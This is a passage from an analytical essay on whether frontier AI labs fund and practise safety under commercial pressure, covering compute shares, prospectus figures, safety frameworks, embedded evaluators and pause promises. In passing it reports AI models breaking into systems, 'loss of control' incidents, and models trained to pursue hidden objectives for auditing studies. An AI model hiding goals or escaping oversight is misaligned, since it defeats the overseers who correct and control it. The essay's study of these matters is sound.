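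Commercial success can still pay for safety this way, and the sums could exceed anything the field has had before. Anthropic has done something similar by contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that stock would be worth $50 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a reply to Calvin in which Amodei listed this contribution among the company's sacrifices. But a charity can fund outside researchers without giving them access to a lab's unreleased models, and that access was one of the main reasons for doing safety research inside a frontier company.

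Funding also doesn't guarantee that anyone listens to the researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the same week that David Robinson resigned. Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, said that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that the problem lay more in their culture than in any specific rule. If he is right, a larger safety budget would fix only part of the problem.

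### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, contains the best figure from any of the three companies. The company proposed that labs report how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well they oversee it.

Anthropic measured how it divided its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% went to safety work, which includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The safety share was 12% in research driven by AI agents, so it must have been below 6% in the rest.

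The number needs some care:

- It covers a single week, which ended just before Anthropic began the review that uncovered Claude's break-ins. The share may have risen since.
- It is a share of research computing, which presumably leaves out the computing that serves customers. If research used half of the company's computing power, safety would get 3% of the total.
- Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. It also says that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some of the research depends more on human expertise, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains.
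- Anthropic sorted the work into categories itself, and some alignment research also makes for better products.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% measure different things, and OpenAI's figure was a promise that it reportedly didn't keep, so the gap between them doesn't show that safety's share has collapsed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number that was bound to look small. Five days earlier, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. Those efforts include policy work and staff time as well as computing, so the two statements are compatible, but many readers had probably imagined more than 6%.

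Anthropic added that it would expect its measurements to change if the industry coordinated on the pace of development. Safety research would presumably get a larger share of processors, since a lab that didn't have to rush its next model could spare more of them. If so, competition is keeping that share down, although competing also brings Anthropic the sales that pay for the processors.

A measurement from a single week can't show whether safety research is keeping pace with capability work. The same measurement would have to be repeated over several years. Anthropic has suggested that other labs regularly publish comparable numbers, although the labs don't yet have a standard method.

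### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, which it made public in October 2026, gives an idea of how much money there was to divide. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports these figures for the first half of the year:

- Revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.
- Computing and infrastructure cost nearly $9 billion, up from $2.3 billion.
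- The operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion. The official loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

Customers were therefore paying for nearly all of Anthropic's running costs. By the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors, and Mowshowitz points out that it still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

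The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had promised roughly $500 billion to suppliers of chips and data centres, including $110 billion to Amazon, $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of SpaceX. Anthropic must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Totals differ depending on which commitments are counted. The Wall Street Journal put the cloud agreements at about $450 billion, while Mowshowitz puts all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

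Spread evenly over ten years, $500 billion is $50 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue ran at an annual rate of about $33 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $67 billion in the third quarter. Only the later rate would have covered the payments to suppliers, leaving about $17 billion a year for everything else. A lab that signs contracts like these gets computing power that safety researchers can use, but it has to keep selling to pay for it. The Los Angeles Times reports that many of Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and that five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

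Investors couldn't learn how much Anthropic spends on safety. Wang and Soni found no such figure in the September draft, and neither the Los Angeles Times nor CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions one in its account of the public version. Companies don't normally break down their research spending by purpose, and safety work would be hard to separate from work on product quality. Still, the figure would have been useful to investors, because Anthropic had given them 93 pages of risks and told them that the market would reward safe systems.

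In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in hand, so even allowing for future payments, its safety research in 2026 was probably limited more by the supply of processors and skilled people than by money. The safety teams had to compete for both with the rest of the company.

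The published figures allow a rough check of the weaker prediction. If all of the nearly $9 billion had gone on research, and the July week was typical, safety's 6% would have come to about $540 million in half a year. This is an upper limit, because much of the computing served customers. In the first half of 2025, the whole computing bill was $2.3 billion. Assuming computing was split between research and customers in the same proportions in both years, safety would have needed about 23% of research computing in 2025 to match its 2026 spending. A share that high would be surprising, so Anthropic's safety research has very likely grown in absolute terms, and probably by a lot.

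There is much less evidence that the stronger prediction has come true, and Anthropic hardly claims that it has. CBS News reports that the company admitted new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that this was a governance problem rather than an ordinary technology risk, because Anthropic wanted investors to fund increasingly autonomous systems while conceding that safety might not keep up. Amodei comes close to agreeing in his September essay. He wrote that he had recently become convinced that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities as well as invest in risk prevention, so that prevention could keep up. He would have had less reason to ask for a slowdown if commercial growth had been advancing prevention and capabilities at the same rate.

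### Moving people

A lab can also change the balance by moving its staff. On 30 November 2026, soon after a stock market listing that Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* calls the largest in history, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model at the same time. Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that dozens of other employees had already moved. Most of that earlier group came from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models).

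Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are roughly 2% of the company and a larger share of its technical staff. Transferring 100 people from capabilities to safety changes the ratio between the two more than hiring 100 new safety researchers, because it also reduces the capabilities staff. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 people working on capabilities and 200 on safety, the ratio is five to one. Hiring 100 more safety researchers would lower it to 3.3 to one. Transferring 100 people would lower it to three to one, leave the wage bill unchanged and slow capability work a little.

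These transfers had little to do with revenue. Anthropic could have made them as a smaller company, and they required it to let other work suffer. That makes them better evidence of its priorities than growth in spending would be, since a rich company can increase every budget at once.

Some of the work these people went to do also protects Anthropic's business. The company has built restricted computing clusters to keep thieves from copying its models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A stolen model could be very dangerous, but the theft would also be a commercial disaster, so any firm in Anthropic's position would guard against it. Moving people to alignment and monitoring is harder to explain as self-protection. Amodei said no incident had prompted the changes.

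### Google DeepMind's missing figure

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published how much it spends on safety research or what share of its computing power it uses for that research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes the cost of developing its general AI models in a broad category in its accounts and does not list safety spending separately.

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team wrote on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in less than two years. The team didn't give its size, and without knowing how fast the rest of Google DeepMind grew, readers can't tell whether safety's share of the staff rose or fell.

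Google's advertising funded DeepMind for most of the lab's history, and the lab built up a respected group of safety researchers without first having to sell a chatbot. Google's money is also commercial, and the company expects something for it, so this case doesn't refute the claim about revenue. But it does suggest that a lab can pay for safety research without selling its most capable models as fast as it can build them.

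### Who benefits from the research

Safety research is worth more if other labs can use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this as part of the reason for founding Anthropic, since other labs could adopt the technical safety methods it published, allowing it to reduce the risk from models it hadn't built. This is also the best argument for judging safety research by its total amount. If a lab publishes a good way to detect hidden goals in a model, five labs can use it at little more cost than one.

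In *Core views*, Anthropic divided its research into *capabilities*, *alignment capabilities* and *alignment science*. It generally keeps capabilities research unpublished. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science research investigates whether those methods work, for example by looking inside a model or provoking it.

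Alignment capabilities research is where safety and profit overlap most, and people in the field have argued for years about whether it counts as safety research. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human intentions, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Anthropic maintains that it was safety research because later methods such as Constitutional AI built on it. A sceptic can reply that it also helped start the commercial race.

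I think both are right, and that this affects how to read any figure on safety spending. A company under commercial pressure will pay for research like RLHF anyway, because customers notice the results. If the convergence argument is to justify a careful company's existence, that company should also pay for research whose results customers won't notice. Neither the 6% figure nor the size of a safety team distinguishes between these two kinds of research.

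Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked at this more directly in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted the 80 they found into nine approaches. A count of papers is a crude measure, since a paper can be trivial or important and labs keep some safety work secret for good reasons. The gaps are more informative. The authors named three areas with few or no papers in which they didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to work:

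- the safety of many AI systems interacting with one another
- designing systems that are safe from the outset
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour

OpenAI recently published internal measurements of how well successive models predict text, as a possible basis for shared safety standards. The measurements are useful to outsiders, though they aren't safety research in this sense. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

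Anthropic has done more work on model organisms than one would expect from its incentives. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, failed.

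## How one company's safety practices spread to its rivals

Copying a rival's safety practice takes more money and time than using its published research. A lab that promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities has to hire testers, give them computing power and sometimes wait for their results while a rival launches. Anthropic's hope for a race to the top depends on rivals accepting this expense and delay because Anthropic accepted them first.

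The process is supposed to work like this:

1. One company adopts a practice that its rivals consider unnecessary or too expensive.
2. It stays competitive, which shows that the practice is affordable.
3. Employees, journalists, officials and perhaps customers ask the rivals why they don't do the same.
4. The rivals match the practice or go further, and the first company has to improve again if it wants to stand out.

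The third step matters a great deal because rivals need only satisfy the people who are asking. Suppose that adopting a practice places burdens of 1, 2, 3 and 5 units on four companies, and that each adopter puts 2 units of pressure on those that haven't adopted it. The first company adopts it out of conviction. The second then faces a burden of 2 and pressure of 2, so it gives in. The pressure rises to 4, which is enough for the third company, and then to 6, which is enough for the fourth. If a more thorough version doubles every company's burden, the first still adopts it, but the second faces a burden of 4 and pressure of only 2, so nobody follows.

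The numbers are invented, but real companies also choose between a cheap version and a thorough one. Outsiders can easily see whether a lab has published a safety framework, but few can tell whether its tests are any good. Published frameworks will therefore probably spread faster than thorough testing.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and attached tests and safeguards to each. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, on 18 December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul.

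Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before then. The others agreed to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same commitments.

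By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework of the intended kind, up from one in September 2023. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

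### What the companies copied

METR compared these policies and found nine recurring elements. Companies name dangerous capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, say how they will protect model weights from theft and limit misuse, and set conditions for halting deployment or development. They also promise to test models thoroughly and at stated times, to have somebody oversee the policy, and to update it.

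The shared outline leaves plenty of room for differences. METR (2025) noted that Nvidia and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophic risk, while xAI and Magic relied much more than the others on numerical benchmarks. Even the first three frameworks differed in ways that matter:

| | First version | Main changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing; stronger safeguards at each safety level | Published risk reports, some with outside reviews; no promise to pause alone |
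| OpenAI | Tests at every doubling; four risk areas, including persuasion; no release of a model rated above "medium" after safeguards | In 2025, two risk levels instead of four, and persuasion no longer tracked |
| Google DeepMind | Tests at every sixfold increase; four risk areas (autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research) | Harmful manipulation and loss of control added |

"Effective computing" means computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. If it grows about a thousandfold, OpenAI's original rule requires ten rounds of tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024), Anthropic's requires five (4⁵ = 1,024), and Google DeepMind's requires three or four. On this point OpenAI's rule was stricter than Anthropic's, as the theory predicts, and Google DeepMind's was less strict than either. But a schedule of frequent tests does little to guarantee their quality, as OpenAI showed when it later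 cut the time it spent on testing.

The later changes look even less like companies steadily copying the strictest framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, that September. OpenAI also wrote in the April revision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so weaker practices could spread between companies too.

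A company can copy a rival's safety practices in form, by publishing the same kind of document with the same vocabulary of thresholds and safeguards, or in substance, by accepting a burden it would otherwise have avoided. The record up to the Seoul summit is good evidence that companies copied the form, but it provides very little evidence about whether they copied the substance.

### Why the policies resemble one another

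Even the form may have spread for reasons other than Anthropic's influence. Governments were asking for something similar, the same advisers worked with several labs, and people moved from one lab to another.

Government pressure is the most serious alternative explanation. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies. Anthropic published its policy six weeks before the summit. OpenAI announced in the last week of October that it was writing a similar policy, five weeks after Anthropic's and days before the summit. Either Anthropic's policy or the summit could explain OpenAI's timing, and the summit may also have led Anthropic to publish sooner.

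The government's list of good practices included "responsible capability scaling", and Google DeepMind wrote that the wider conversation under that name had informed its first framework. Google DeepMind therefore acknowledged an outside influence, but it came from companies, officials and researchers together.

Shared advisers are just as hard to rule out as an explanation for the similarities. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in early 2023. It advised Anthropic on its policy, and a week after Anthropic published it, METR explained the general idea for other developers. By August 2025, METR (2025) had put a ready-made framework for a hypothetical developer in the public domain, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI and secondarily on METR's own comparison of existing policies. Companies then had little need to study their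 rivals, so similar wording in a framework published after that date is almost no evidence of imitation.

Staff movements explain less of the spread. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies' safety researchers shared a background. But Jan Leike and John Schulman, who made the best-known later moves, also went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Their moves would not have brought Anthropic's policy to OpenAI, and both men left after OpenAI had published its framework.

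Some practices spread by agreement, without one company shaming another into adopting them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results.

Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. Dated drafts would show whether OpenAI started work on its framework before September 2023. Employees at rival companies could say whether they had used Anthropic's policy to argue for one of their own. If Anthropic's example was the main cause, rivals should also have copied burdensome details that no government or adviser had requested, and done so when no deadline was near. Companies should have published at about the same time, just before the deadline, if governments were the main cause.

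Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published within about a week of the Paris summit, so I think the government explanation is clearly better for them. We can't tell from the evidence which of the two explanations is better for OpenAI in 2023.

However, the two explanations overlap. Officials in Seoul could ask sixteen companies for frameworks partly because three companies had already shown what one looked like. Amodei has said that a leading company's conduct affects what regulators think they can ask for, and the Seoul commitments fit this well. On this account, Anthropic's example reached most of its rivals through governments, which also set the deadline.

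### Promises and disclosures

Several groups of researchers have checked what companies did after signing voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers eight promises that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023 and from eight more companies that September. The companies agreed to make sure their products were safe before release, secure their systems and earn the public's trust.

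The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company behind the frontier could sign without taking on any obligations until it caught up. The September version used each company's own best model as the threshold, so the commitments could apply to later signatories even while they were behind the frontier.

The researchers turned the promises into a detailed scoring scheme and used it to grade the public disclosures of sixteen companies, including one that had joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

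A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it doesn't discuss. But a race to the top depends on pressure between rivals, and a promise creates none if nobody can see whether it is kept. OpenAI's first place also doesn't fit the account in which Anthropic always leads and the others follow.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, takes a broader view. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about matters such as their data, computing, risk tests and users. These are the results of its first three editions:

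| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40 |

In October 2023, a month after publishing its pioneering safety policy, Anthropic scored lowest of the three. Within seven months all three had improved and were within four points of one another. Scores rose partly because the researchers asked companies to submit information in 2024, and many disclosed things they hadn't published before. The 2025 edition had many new questions and a different set of companies, so the fall in the average score exaggerates any real decline. Comparisons between companies in the same year are safer, and in 2025 the three were further apart again, with OpenAI 11 points behind Anthropic.

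The followers look better in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for pauses in AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. Between December 2024 and December 2025 Anthropic's overall grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C. This is roughly what a race to the top would look like, with the leader improving slowly and the others catching up, although the panel changed its criteria between editions. The companies had also become more alike mostly in areas that matter less for the worst risks. In July 2025 no company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI smarter than people.

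### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the clearest case of a missed promise, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model came out in 2025, and the card was only six pages long. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) reports that a longer document appeared in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI (2025), the campaign group that published the letter, cited Google's promises to test models "before deploying" them, to be open about the testing and to disclose any role outsiders played. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. They also wanted a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of outside testers.

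Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. The reply addressed the testing more than the delay. But the lawmakers had also complained that Google wouldn't confirm whether the institute had taken part, and outside pressure had now led it to do so.

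Google's conduct wasn't unusual. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin, as Nolan notes, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Companies can also follow one another in publishing less about safety.

Google did much better in October 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 14 pages in the new model's card and 217 in its safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the kind of information that the lawmakers had found missing, though Mowshowitz complains about scores that he couldn't interpret and comparisons chosen to flatter the model. By then Google's rivals were publishing long reports, the lawmakers had embarrassed it, and the European code of practice had arrived, so it is hard to say which of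 these led to the improvement.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had tried something similar decades before. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. Members had to adopt the codes, but in the early years the association didn't send independent inspectors or punish members who fell short.

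In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with non-members' from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law required from factories. They found that members were improving more slowly.

Both groups can get cleaner while this happens. In a hypothetical example, members cut their emissions from 100 to 80 and non-members cut theirs from 50 to 35. Members can truthfully advertise a 20% reduction, although non-members managed 30%. An industry's own record of progress is therefore poor evidence that its voluntary programme works.

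King and Lenox's result doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, since the ones that joined may have differed from the start. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study and still found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

The comparison with AI holds in several respects. One lab's accident can harm the reputation of all of them, so each has an interest in the others' safety but is also tempted to leave the safety work to them. Labs get some public credit as soon as they sign a voluntary commitment, and for most of the period since 2023, a lab that broke one risked little more than bad press.

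The comparison fails in other ways. Responsible Care began as a joint programme, while Anthropic's policy began as one company's example, and a handful of famous labs are easier to watch than hundreds of chemical companies. Nobody can repeat King and Lenox's test on AI, because nearly all the leading Western labs signed the same commitments, leaving no good group of non-members to compare them with, and no law has produced a measure of AI risk as simple as pounds of toxic chemicals. An AI safety programme could therefore fail as Responsible Care did and still look successful.

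The trade association later required outside auditors to certify its members. The AI companies came to a similar idea in 2026.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees. Within a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

This is the best evidence so far that one company's example can influence another. No summit or legal deadline fell on that weekend. OpenAI had had a reason to bring in outsiders since the Hugging Face breach in July, but it made the larger promise only after Amodei had made his. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the investigators only two days on site at first and six in total.

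The practice was less new than the announcements suggested. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier trial assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. Anthropic had also let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring and security systems. Amodei added a place inside the company and a public promise for rivals to match.

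Evaluators quickly tried to define what would count as embedded evaluation. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026) asked for evaluators who keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommended continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the lab's decisions.

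Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet these conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Anthropic would also pay for the work directly. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

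Anthropic then offered much better terms to METR, a non-profit. It announced them on 15 October, a day after METR published its own proposal and a few days after the Reuters story. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic was setting the example for its rivals, but it also seems to have needed some outside pressure.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It had been able to read Anthropic's terms for a month. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with the terms of OpenAI's most detailed agreement, the one with Apollo:

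| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information that is secret, risky or impractical to share |
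| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | Redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee with bad news about the company might reasonably keep quiet.

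Under the other agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

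Critics compared the scheme with the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back.

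OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The answer has some merit, because six people for four months is much more than the six days OpenAI allowed after the breach, and Anthropic's agreements with evaluators other than METR are also limited. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report, currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

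But the absence of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had already shown was possible. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme because nobody forced OpenAI into it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. I agree on both points. OpenAI copied the form of the practice in a day and some of the substance in two months.

Anthropic's example also explains the second stage less well than the first. OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord of late September and, as Mowshowitz observes, didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that California sued OpenAI that same week over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". By November, OpenAI had political and legal reasons to let assessors in, regardless of what Anthropic was doing.

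Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators by early December. The evaluators' letter cites a post by Hassabis as one of several in which industry leaders called for them, but Hassabis no longer runs the lab from day to day. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become its chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead it. The company has been developing its own kind of outside testing, a project it announced two weeks before Amodei's pledge. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests run in cryptographically secure environments. This may make test results more trustworthy, but it does not replace reading training records or interviewing the people who built the model.

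Google signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which Google could do without having evaluators work in its offices.

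## Holding back alone: promises to pause and actual delays

Delaying a model is the hardest test of whether a lab will put safety ahead of its commercial interests. The lab loses time, and rivals that carry on can take its customers and its lead. That is a greater sacrifice than the money and privacy it gives up by letting assessors into its offices. Such a delay is a form of unilateral restraint, a limit that puts one company at a disadvantage because its rivals don't accept it too.

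Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of the second, and either would build a dangerous new kind of model as soon as it could. If the leader alone waits six weeks, the model arrives six weeks later and the lead halves. If it alone waits six months, the model arrives only three months later, because the second lab builds it, and the former leader ends up three months behind. If only the second lab waits, the model isn't delayed. If both wait six months, the model arrives six months later and the leader is still three months ahead.

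The example slightly understates the value of unilateral restraint. In Gan's model, rivals partly match one lab's slowdown, and a lab that waits at least avoids causing a disaster with its own AI system. Still, the example helps explain why all three companies came to attach conditions to their promises.

### Promises and their exceptions

OpenAI made the most generous promise. Its 2018 Charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It said it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions.

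OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn this Charter clause or applied it to anyone. The company came closest to applying it in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, as The Information reported. Amodei turned them down, and it isn't clear that the directors approached Anthropic because of the Charter.

The clause is easy to keep, because OpenAI decides both whether a rival is careful and whether it is close to success. It also depends on one project being visibly ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises Anthropic's June warning that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. If OpenAI had believed this and trusted Anthropic, it might have started to think about the clause. But when several labs are only a few months apart, each can say that no rival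 is close enough to success to deserve its help.

Anthropic made a more practical promise in 2023, in its original Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next AI Safety Level before the required safeguards were ready.

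Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards an imminent global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in October 2024, extended it to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, though it would also press the US government to act. That situation is far less unusual than the first and could arise from ordinary competition.

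Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the company had promised in 2023.

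The other two companies wrote similar exceptions. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to say that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. OpenAI followed in April with the clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

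- It would confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI's exception is the most carefully limited of the three. In the same document, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified safeguards to match. By the spring of 2025, all three companies, starting with Anthropic, had said publicly that their caution depended partly on their rivals.

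### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compare it with the earlier versions, and the main losses are these:

- Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.
- It stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead and now specifies them only for the next level.
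- It turned its promise of security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry.
- It had promised to argue in writing that the risks were acceptable once a model could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. It replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and recommended such an argument without promising it.

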